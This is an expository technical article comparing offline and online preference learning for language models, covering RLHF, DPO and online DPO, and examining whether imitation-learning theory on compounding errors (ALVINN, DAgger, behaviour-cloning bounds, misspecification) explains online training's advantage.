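# Offline and online preference learning and the problem of compounding errors

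## Preference learning with fixed and with fresh data

Preference learning is a family of methods for adjusting a language model using comparisons. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better, and training then shifts the model towards responses like the better one. In offline training, the set of comparisons is fixed before training starts. In online training, the model generates new responses during training, and a person or a program judges them. Online training often gives better results, and one popular explanation is compounding error, an idea from robotics. A system that learned from fixed recordings makes a small mistake, lands in a situation that the recordings never covered, and so makes further mistakes. It is much less clear that this explanation fits language models.

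### A driver who stays in lane

ALVINN, the system described in Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, illustrates the robotics argument. It was a small neural network that steered a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University, taking a 30 by 32 pixel camera image as input and producing a steering direction as output. The network learned by imitating a human driver. Its training target for each image was the direction in which the person was steering at that moment. About five minutes of this training, at 4 miles per hour, prepared it for a new kind of road.

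Pomerleau saw a flaw in the basic version of the scheme. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so every recorded image shows the road from the middle. When the network drives, it sometimes drifts slightly to one side. The training data has no examples of the off-centre view paired with the steering that would bring the van back. The network's next command is therefore more likely to be wrong than the last, and a wrong command moves the van further off centre.

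He fixed this by generating the missing views. Software shifted and rotated each image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off, and a simple steering model supplied the correction for each. The network never had to drive to get this data. The trouble came from a gap in the recordings, and letting the learner act for itself is only one way to fill such a gap.

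A learner's own past actions can also mislead it more directly. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that learns to stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always braking at the next, so the previous action predicts braking very well. On the road, the car's own last action is an input to its next decision, so if it brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking.

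A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives probabilities for the next action in each situation, or state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, and the horizon $H$ is the number of decisions in it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $d_\pi$ for the distribution of states, averaged over the episode, when $\pi$ chooses the actions. Behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of an expert's recorded actions, makes the error small on $d_{\pi^*}$, the distribution of states that the expert policy $\pi^*$ produces. The trained policy $\pi$ then has to work on $d_\pi$, and the difference between these two distributions is called covariate shift.

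Covariate shift can also cause errors to compound. A policy that errs on 1% of its decisions, regardless of earlier mistakes, makes on average one mistake in 100 decisions and ten in 1,000. Errors compound when the total grows faster than this because early mistakes make later ones more likely or more harmful. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the worst-case bound on the damage grows with the square of the horizon. But Spencer and colleagues found that plain behaviour cloning gave excellent results on the benchmarks then in common use. They attributed this to the benchmarks being easy enough that a sufficiently flexible policy could reproduce the expert almost exactly, which left few errors to compound.

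### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

*Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) describes how a language model fits this scheme. The starting state $s_0$ is the prompt. The model is the policy, and its action $a_0$ is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The new state $s_1$ is the old text followed by that token. This repeats until the response is complete, and the response is the trajectory.

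Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict each next token of human-written answers, is behaviour cloning. During training the model always continues a human author's text, but during use it continues its own. Suppose that a model answering a question about Australia has just written that the capital is Sydney. Careful authors seldom make such an error, so their answers contain few examples of how to continue after it, whether by retracting the claim or by building on it, just as recordings of careful driving contain few off-centre views of the road.

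The analogy with driving is imperfect because a van's next camera image depends on the road, the tyres and the traffic, while a language model's next state is the current text with the chosen token appended. Anyone with the model can therefore generate as many complete trajectories as their computing budget allows, without a van or the risk of a crash. But the model still sees every earlier token, so the dependence on past actions that caused trouble in the braking car example is always present.

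The length of the horizon also depends on what counts as a decision. If each token is an action, a 500-token response has $H = 500$. In a conversation the action might instead be a turn, and in a software task a step. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers who tune language models on preferences commonly treat the whole response as one action. Then $H = 1$, and there is no later decision for an error to affect. But the model still writes token by token, so the choice of action doesn't by itself determine whether errors compound.

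### From comparisons to a reward model

Preference data show only which of two responses someone liked better, which is less information than a demonstration of what an expert would write. People often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an exemplary one. Each record contains a prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the dispreferred response $y_l$ ($w$ for "winner" and $l$ for "loser").

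To learn from such records one needs a link between comparisons and quality. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every response has a hidden score, or reward. If two responses to the same prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference in reward counts. A response that scores 2 beats one that scores 1 about 73% of the time, and so does a response that scores 12 against one that scores 11. The model has a built-in limit: since scores always put responses in order, it cannot represent a group of raters who on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

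Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that grew up around this model. Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning. They then sample pairs of responses from the fine-tuned model, collect human preferences between them, and use this fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$ to train a reward model $r_\phi$. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and training minimises

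$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

In words, the reward model should give high probability to the choices that the raters made.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy $\pi_\theta$ generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

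$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term penalizes the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the policy and a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The reference policy is normally the fine-tuned model from which training began, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

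Both terms are averages over responses from $\pi_\theta$ itself. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) stresses that computing and optimising the penalty therefore requires fresh samples from the policy being trained. Old responses cannot directly show how far the policy has moved on the responses it now gives.

### Direct preference optimisation

Running this pipeline means keeping several large models in play and sampling from one of them throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to drop both the separate reward model and the sampling. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has a known form:

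$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\Big).$$

The best policy takes the reference policy's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that rises with the reward, and rescales by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But the equation also runs backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the policy:

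$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the trainable policy in place of the optimal one gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)\big],$$

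$$\rho_w = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}, \qquad \rho_l = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The loss is an average over the records in the dataset and depends on two log-ratios, $\rho_w$ for the preferred response and $\rho_l$ for the dispreferred one. In the first fraction, $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ is the probability of the preferred response under the policy being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$ is its probability under the frozen reference policy. The second fraction contains the corresponding probabilities for the dispreferred response.

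Some invented numbers for one pair show the loss at work. Let the reference policy give the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the dispreferred one −38, so that it leans the wrong way. Before any training the policy equals the reference, both fractions are 1, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = \log 2$, or about 0.693. After some updates the policy gives the two responses −39 and −41. The log-ratio for the preferred response is $-39-(-40) = 1$, and for the dispreferred response it is $-41-(-38) = -3$. The difference is 4. With $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is

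$$-\log\sigma(0.1\times 4) = -\log 0.599 \approx 0.513.$$

It has fallen, as it should, and the pair now affects the parameters less. A pair's weight is large when the policy's implied rewards rank the two responses wrongly, and this pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.40.

Suppose instead that the updates had left the log-probabilities at −42 and −44. The log-ratios are then −2 and −6, the difference is again 4, and the loss is again 0.513, although the preferred response has become about seven times less probable than it was at the start. Lambert warns of this in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, and shows a training run on a one-billion-parameter model in which the gap between the two responses widened while the preferred response's log-probability could still drift down. The probability that both responses lose goes to other responses, which may not appear in the dataset.

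In theory, DPO and the standard pipeline optimise the same objective, so an ideal learner with unlimited data would do equally well with either. They differ in practice because real datasets are finite and leave most possible responses unjudged.

### Three workflows

DPO on a fixed dataset is the simplest arrangement. In its original form, developers sample pairs of responses from the reference policy, people label them, and the model trains on the stored pairs without generating new responses. In practice, developers often reuse a public dataset whose responses came from other models. When the model that produced the data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference policy on the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch between the data and the reference policy. According to Lambert, most modern DPO uses preferences from a strong language model rather than from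 people.

The standard pipeline, by contrast, uses the preference dataset only to fit the reward model. The policy learns from its own new responses, which the reward model scores. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) likewise distinguishes offline methods, which fit the policy directly to the preference data, from online methods, which fit a reward model to those data and use it to label the policy's responses.

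A third arrangement repeats a cycle of sampling, judging and updating, often with the DPO loss as the update rule. In online DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them all. The highest-scoring response is taken as preferred and the lowest-scoring as dispreferred. The DPO loss is applied to these pairs, and the cycle starts again with new responses. Variants compare the policy's outputs with one another directly, as self-play does, or replace the reward model with a prompted language model or a program that checks answers.

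| Workflow | Where the responses come from | Where the judgements come from |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | The starting model or other models, sampled before training | People or a strong model, recorded before training |
| Reinforcement learning against a reward model | The policy under training, sampled throughout | A reward model fitted beforehand to recorded comparisons |
| Repeated rounds of sampling, judging and updating | The current policy or a recent version of it, sampled every round | A reward model, a language model or an answer checker; occasionally people |

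The sampling model can be synchronised with the trained model more or less often. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, vary the number $s$ of parameter updates between synchronisations. Setting $s = 1$ gives fully online training, where every batch of responses comes from the latest parameters, and $s = \infty$ gives offline training, where all the responses come from the starting model. They also ran values of 5, 10 and 100, which they call semi-online. When $s$ is greater than 1, the sampler need not wait for each update, so it can generate many responses in parallel.

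### Online, on-policy and freshly labelled

*BPO* (2024), which proposes a method for online preference training, distinguishes "online" from "on-policy", two terms that writers often use interchangeably. Training is online if new samples from intermediate versions of the policy enter the data. It is on-policy only if it consistently uses samples from the current version. A developer who keeps the responses from five earlier rounds and trains on all of them is working online with mostly off-policy data. Conversely, a fixed dataset sampled from the starting model is on-policy for the first update and becomes increasingly off-policy after that. Even methods described as online seldom meet a strict definition of the term. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) states in a footnote that its methods are only partly online, because they collect data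 in batches after each model update.

Most online training pairs new responses with an old source of judgement, so confusing new responses with new human labels is a more consequential mistake. A model can easily write thousands of responses, but Sun points out that asking people to rate every one is usually infeasible. In the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, even the fully online runs used an existing reward model for open-ended requests and an automatic checker with reference answers for mathematics, and nobody supplied new preferences during training. Sun aptly describes RLHF as online learning from offline data.

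In the driving case, Ross and colleagues remedied compounding error by letting the learner's policy act and having the expert label the states it reached, so both the states and the labels were fresh. When a policy trains against a frozen reward model, only the responses are fresh. The policy gets feedback on its own mistakes, but from a model that learned from earlier responses and may be unreliable on the new ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists "no distribution shift" among the advantages of online DPO. That is roughly true of the policy's training data but false of the reward model, because the responses it must score move further from its own training data as the policy changes.

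Swamy and colleagues offer limited evidence that up-to-date judgements have value beyond that of fresh responses. In their main experiments, on simulated control tasks, the learner could query the true preference at any time and keep updating its reward model. When they froze the reward model partway through training, performance declined consistently, although the policy went on generating new behaviour. These tasks are very different from language modelling, and a reward model for text may generalise better or worse than theirs did. Still, an experiment that changes responses and labels together cannot show which of them produced the gain.

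Some researchers state definitely that online training avoids compounding errors. In a table of preference-learning methods, Swamy and colleagues mark DPO as vulnerable to these errors and online methods, including PPO, as robust. Sun argues that RLHF beats supervised fine-tuning because it alleviates the same problem. They are right only if errors compound in models trained on preferences, meaning that an early mistake makes later ones more frequent or more harmful and total error grows faster than the length of the response. Compounding must also be the reason online training does better, which it would not be if fresh data helped just as much when every response was a single decision.

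## What theory says about sequential decisions learned from fixed data

The most precise results on when errors compound come from imitation learning, where the learner has recordings of an expert's actions and never sees a reward. Most are bounds on how much worse than the expert a learner can do, given its error rate or its number of recordings. For about a decade these bounds strongly favoured online training. Later work narrowed that advantage a good deal, though under conditions that a language model may not meet.

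### From one mistake to a quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell consider a learner that copies the expert well in the states the expert reaches. Suppose that an episode has $H$ steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability, averaged over the steps, that the learner picks a different action from the expert in a state the expert reached. Behaviour cloning makes $\varepsilon$ small, and a developer can estimate it on recordings held back from training. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of an episode under policy $\pi$. The bound then follows in four stages.

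1. Until its first mistake the learner has taken exactly the expert's actions. It is therefore in a state that the expert would also have reached, and the error rate measured on the recordings applies.
2. The probability of at least one mistake by step $t$ is at most the sum of the error probabilities up to that step. Over the whole episode they sum to $H\varepsilon$, so the probability never exceeds $H\varepsilon$.
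3. After a mistake the learner may be somewhere that the recordings never covered. They give no information about what it does there, so the analysis assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step.
4. Each step therefore adds at most $H\varepsilon$ to the expected cost, and there are $H$ steps:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le H \cdot H\varepsilon = \varepsilon H^2.$$

The square comes from the third step, which is an assumption about what happens after a mistake. This assumption does not depend on the error rate on the expert's states.

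Some numbers show how much depends on this assumption. Let $\varepsilon = 0.001$ at every step, and suppose first that each error costs one step and has no further effect. The expected loss is $\varepsilon H$, which is 0.1 steps when $H = 100$ and 0.2 when $H = 200$. Now suppose that the learner never finds its way back after the first error. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write the expected loss in this case as a sum over the moment of the first error. That error falls on step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs the remaining $H - t + 1$ steps, so the loss is

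$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;=\; H - \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\big).$$

| Horizon | Loss if each error costs one step | Loss if the first error loses every remaining step | The bound $\varepsilon H^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps doubles the loss when errors stay isolated and nearly quadruples it when the learner never recovers from its first error. In the second case, the growth slows at longer horizons because the loss cannot exceed the number of steps. The probability that this learner has made an error by step 1,000 is 63%. A developer who measured only $\varepsilon$ on held-out recordings couldn't tell the two learners apart.

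Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but then has to predict from its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes is the same as if each error made every later output wrong until another error reversed it. With an error rate of $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the expected number is about 4.7 in 100 outputs and 17.7 in 200.

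Most real tasks lie between the two columns. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests replacing the number of decisions in the bound with an effective horizon, meaning how long any one mistake can keep causing losses. If a mistake stops mattering after five steps, the expected loss is about $5\varepsilon H$, or 0.5 steps at $H = 100$ and 1 at $H = 200$. That is five times the loss from isolated errors, but it still grows linearly with episode length, so the errors don't compound.

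### DAgger

Ross and Bagnell first removed the covariate shift behind the quadratic bound by training a separate policy for each step. In Bagnell's description, the first policy drives for one step, then the teacher takes over, and the teacher's actions at the second step become the training data for the second policy. The two learned policies then drive for two steps before the teacher takes over again, and the process repeats for later steps. Each policy trains on the states its predecessors produce, including those caused by their mistakes. This works in theory, but a drive with thousands of steps would need thousands of policies trained one after another.

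DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the practical version by Ross and colleagues. It trains a single policy over several rounds:

1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a policy on the recordings by supervised learning.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states, and store the answers without carrying them out.
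4. Add these pairs of states and expert actions to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Return to step 2. After $N$ rounds, keep the policy that performs best in validation.

If the learner drifts towards the edge of the road in one round, the next round's data contain the view from the edge and the expert's correction. Keeping the old data stops the policy from forgetting what it learned. In the early rounds the expert can also take some actions itself, since a bad policy may mostly visit states that a better one would never reach.

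Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off. A policy trained only on a human player's laps kept falling, and more laps did not help because they were all alike and showed no recoveries. After 15 rounds, the DAgger policy never fell. Bagnell reports that the policy trained on human laps fell three or four times per lap, while DAgger had almost no falls with the same number of labelled examples. The gain must therefore have come from which states the expert labelled.

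A second experiment used Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The program always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right up against one. The cloned policy regularly got stuck in that position, and extra recordings again did not help. The policy trained with DAgger reached the position during its own play and learned to get out of it.

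Their third task, reading handwritten words letter by letter, is the closest to text generation. The policy takes the image of a letter and its own guess at the previous letter, and an action's only effect is to become an input to the next one. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The improvement is much smaller than on the kart track. Words in the dataset average about eight letters, and Ross and colleagues note that the policy's own output makes up only a small part of its input, so one misread letter can cause few further errors.

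### What one wrong action costs

Fresh data help DAgger only if the expert can show a way back, and the theory expresses this with a quantity called recoverability. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ and then letting the expert finish the episode. Recoverability is the most that a single wrong action can add:

$$\mu = \max_{t,\,s,\,a}\,\big[\,Q_t(s,a) - Q_t(s,\pi^*(s))\,\big],$$

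where the maximum covers the states that the learner can reach. If a good driver can bring the car back to the middle of the lane within five steps of any steering error, $\mu$ is at most 5. The name is slightly confusing, because a low value means that mistakes are easy to repair.

Now let $\varepsilon_\pi$ be the learner's error rate on the states that it reaches itself, rather than on the expert's. Ross and colleagues prove that

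$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \mu H \varepsilon_\pi.$$

This follows from comparing episodes in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert does the rest. With $t = 0$ the expert acts throughout, and with $t = H$ the learner does. Raising $t$ by one changes who acts at a single step, and the expert completes the episode either way. The change raises the cost only if the learner picks a different action from the expert at that step, and then by at most $\mu$. The probability of a different action is $\varepsilon_\pi$ on average, and going from $t = 0$ to $t = H$ takes $H$ such changes, so the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most $\mu H\varepsilon_\pi$.

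With an error rate of 0.001 and $\mu = 5$, the bound is 0.5 steps at $H = 100$ and 1 step at $H = 200$. But when a mistake cannot be repaired, a single wrong action can ruin every remaining step, $\mu$ is as large as $H$, and the bound is $\varepsilon_\pi H^2$ again. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that in this case training on the learner's own states has no better guarantee than cloning. Once a car is wrecked, the expert's advice helps very little because every action is about equally bad, and the learner can only try to crash less often. The kart game avoided this problem by putting a fallen kart back in the centre of the track.

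The error rate in this bound is also harder to keep low than the one in the quadratic bound. DAgger guarantees that after enough rounds, a number that grows roughly with $\mu H$, at least one of its policies has an extra cost of about $\mu H\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states that the rounds produced. If no available policy can match the expert in both ordinary states and the unusual ones that early policies reach, $\varepsilon_N$ is large and the guarantee is weak. Bagnell describes two possible outcomes: either the supervised learning problem becomes too hard, or some round yields a policy whose total error is proportional to the horizon.

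### Whole trajectories as the unit of learning

The comparison between $\varepsilon H^2$ for cloning and $\mu H\varepsilon_\pi$ for DAgger became the standard theoretical argument for online imitation. It treats the error rate as fixed as the horizon grows. But longer trajectories also contain more decisions to learn from, so the same number of trajectories may produce a lower error rate per step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) redid the analysis in terms of the number of recorded trajectories, and most of cloning's disadvantage disappeared.

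They study behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is also the usual loss in supervised fine-tuning. Given $n$ recorded trajectories, it chooses from a class of policies $\Pi$ the one that minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log \pi\big(a_h^i \mid s_h^i\big).$$

Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, the inner sum is the log-probability that the policy would take all of one trajectory's recorded actions in turn. Minimising the loss therefore fits the probability of whole trajectories.

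A stripped-down case shows what this buys. Suppose that $\Pi$ is a list of a million deterministic policies, that the expert is one of them, and that there are 10,000 recordings. Take a policy that would depart from the expert at some point in a fraction $p$ of episodes. The chance that it agrees with every action in all 10,000 recordings is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which is tiny unless $p$ is small. Allowing for a million candidates and a 1% chance of bad luck, any policy that survives the test has

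$$p \le \frac{\log(10^6/0.01)}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0018.$$

This calculation does not involve the horizon $H$. Even if the first departure ruins the whole episode, the expected loss is at most $pH$. This bound grows linearly with the horizon, from about 0.18 steps at $H = 100$ to about 0.37 at $H = 200$.

The older bound still holds. A policy that departs from the expert in a fraction $p$ of episodes has a per-step error rate $\varepsilon$ of at least $p/H$, so $pH$ is at most $\varepsilon H^2$. The worked example kept the error rate at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ as the episodes got longer. If the number of recordings is fixed instead, a policy that makes rare, isolated slips has a lower per-step error rate on long episodes than on short ones, so the quadratic growth in the table doesn't occur.

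The full proof does the same thing for policies that give probabilities, using a distance between the trajectories of the learner and those of the expert. The squared Hellinger distance is

$$D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}, \mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\big) = \sum_{\tau}\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}(\tau)} - \sqrt{\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}(\tau)}\Big)^2,$$

where $\tau$ runs over all possible trajectories and $\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(\tau)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ produces $\tau$. When the expert is deterministic, it never produces a trajectory that contains a departure from its own rule. For such a trajectory the second square root is zero, and the term is just the learner's probability of producing it. The probability that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in an episode is therefore at most $D_H^2$. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and $R$, the expected loss is at most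 $R\,D_H^2$. Standard theory for maximum likelihood supplies the other half: when the expert belongs to $\Pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Together these bound the loss by $2R\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = H$ and the bound grows linearly with the horizon $H$. If the episode earns a single reward of at most 1, as when a judge marks a whole answer right or wrong, then $R = 1$ and the bound does not depend explicitly on the horizon.

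All this depends on $\log|\Pi|$ staying the same as episodes get longer. It does when the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model uses the same weights for every token.

Foster and colleagues also show that online imitation cannot improve on this rate without further assumptions about the policy class, even in simple environments. A small example makes this plausible. Suppose that one episode in $n$ starts in a rare state and stays there throughout, and that only the expert knows the right action in it. A learner that sees $n$ episodes has about a 37% chance of never seeing the rare state. Being able to question the expert doesn't help, because the learner can't ask about a state it hasn't seen. If it guesses wrong, it loses all $H$ steps of every such episode, so its expected loss is on the order of $H/n$ whether it trains online or offline. This happens even though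 mistakes are easy to repair, since a single wrong action loses only one step and so $\mu = 1$.

When the expert is stochastic, like a writer who could reasonably continue a sentence in several ways, a learner that chooses a different word has not necessarily made a mistake. The bound on the loss then depends on the distance $D_H$ itself rather than on its square, so it shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings. With the million policies and 10,000 recordings of the earlier example, the bound as a share of the maximum reward is about 0.06 for a stochastic expert and 0.004 for a deterministic one. Halving the bound takes four times as many recordings for a stochastic expert and twice as many for a deterministic one, but the quadratic growth does not return in either case. Foster and colleagues refine the bound with a term for how much the expert's random choices affect the outcome,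 so a writer who varies only between equally good phrasings is nearly as easy to learn from as one who never varies.

On two of their three tasks, Walker2d (a simulated two-legged robot) and an Atari game, the cloned policy's shortfall against the expert stayed about flat as the horizon varied, which agrees with the theory. On the third, where a model learns to generate Dyck strings, sequences of brackets that must close in the right order, the shortfall rose with the horizon. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the bound also depends on the difficulty of the learning problem, and a longer string may require the model to keep track of more open brackets. But it makes the result harder to apply to language models, because the guarantee concerns length alone, and longer text outputs are often harder in other ways too.

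### A lower bound that does grow with the square

Four years earlier, Rajaraman and colleagues had proved what looks like the opposite. They showed that for any learner there is a task on which its expected loss is at least on the order of

$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,H^2}{N},$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $N$ the number of expert trajectories. The bound holds even when the expert is deterministic, and even when the learner may act for itself and question the expert as it goes.

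The two results are consistent because they concern different classes of policy. Rajaraman and colleagues let the expert follow a different rule at every step, so knowing the right action in a state at step 7 doesn't help the learner choose the right action in the same state at step 8. The learner has to fill in $H$ separate tables of actions, one for each step. With 10,000 recordings of 500 steps each, every table gets 10,000 decisions, whereas a single table for all steps would get 5 million. In Foster and colleagues' notation, a class of policies with a separate table for each step has $\log|\Pi| = H|\mathcal{S}|\log|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Substituting this into a bound proportional to $H\log|\Pi|/n$ gives a factor of $H^2$, because the learner has $H$ times as much to learn as it would with a single table.

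The lower bound gives no reason to prefer online training either. Rajaraman and colleagues observe that behaviour cloning already achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, so DAgger and similar methods cannot beat it in the worst case. In the tasks behind the bound, a learner that enters an unfamiliar state can lose much of the episode, which makes $\mu$ comparable to $H$ and removes DAgger's advantage. They also note a weakness in Ross and Bagnell's example of quadratic loss. The example assumes a policy that errs at rate $\varepsilon$, but behaviour cloning makes no errors there when given one expert trajectory.

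Knowing how actions change the state did help in their analysis, because a learner with this knowledge can simulate where its own choices would lead without consulting the expert again. Their algorithm for this case copies the expert in states that appear in the recordings, and elsewhere chooses actions that make its overall pattern of visited states resemble the expert's. With a deterministic expert, its loss grows as $H^{3/2}$ for a given amount of data, or linearly in $H$ if one accepts slower improvement with more data. This knowledge is always available for a language model, because adding a token to a text has a perfectly predictable result. The numerical bounds don't transfer, though, because they depend on the number of states, and the possible texts of even a few hundred tokens vastly outnumber the examples in any dataset.

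### Policies that cannot match the expert

The favourable result for cloning assumes that the expert is in the policy class, meaning that some setting of the model's parameters would reproduce the expert exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, examine what happens when no setting does, which is called misspecification. Their examples include a model of limited size trained on the full variety of internet text, and a small model trained to copy a stronger one. Misspecification can also occur in robotics, where an expert may see things that the learner's sensors don't.

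Training may then fail to find the best available approximation. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which the class contains a policy whose squared Hellinger distance from the expert is at most some small $\kappa$, but minimising the logarithmic loss selects a policy whose distance is on the order of $\kappa H$, until it reaches the maximum possible value. If $\kappa$ is 0.001, the selected policy's distance may be around 0.1 for 100 tokens and 0.2 for 200, up to a constant factor. The loss bound multiplies this distance by the total reward available, so the guarantee is again quadratic in $H$ when every step carries a reward.

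The approximation factor $C$ measures this damage. It is the ratio, given plentiful data, of the selected policy's squared distance from the policy that produced the recordings to the smallest squared distance any available policy achieves. The recordings contain enough information to keep $C$ constant at any sequence length $H$, but the known method for doing so requires an optimisation that is impractical for real models. Modifying the logarithmic loss gives a practical method whose $C$ grows roughly in proportion to $H$. Provably, no objective that sums a separate loss for each token can do better in the worst case. This limit also applies to the objectives of online imitation algorithms, so collecting fresh states alone does not remove it.

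For a simplified kind of language model with fixed features and learned weights, they show that no efficient algorithm can entirely avoid a factor that grows with $H$, under a standard cryptographic assumption. With a vocabulary of two tokens, they give a polynomial-time algorithm that uses more computation to reduce the factor to about $H/K$ for any chosen constant $K$.

Misspecification probably explains the kart results as well. The controller was a linear function of a 25 by 19 pixel image, and such a function probably can't reproduce a human player exactly. If it could, extra laps should have steadily reduced the falls under the theory of Foster and colleagues, but they didn't. DAgger's success on the same track is compatible with the barrier, which concerns the worst case. A simple controller that couldn't imitate the player everywhere could still learn to steer back from the edge,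 which was nearly all that mattered on that track. The pattern also fits Spencer and colleagues' observation that cloning does well on benchmarks where a flexible policy can copy the expert almost perfectly.

How far a large language model is from the text or teacher it imitates has to be measured, and theory gives only partial guidance. Rohatgi and colleagues note that the logarithmic loss avoids the problem if some policy in the class is close to the expert in chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure than the Hellinger distance. The chi-squared divergence can be infinite even when the Hellinger distance is small, so good average imitation isn't enough to show that a policy meets this condition.

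### Continuous actions

Errors can grow much faster than the square of the horizon $H$ when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or motor torques. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some such systems, the learner's error when it acts on its own exceeds its error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with $H$. For example, a deviation of 0.001 that grows by 10% per step reaches about 14 after 100 steps and about 190,000 after 200.

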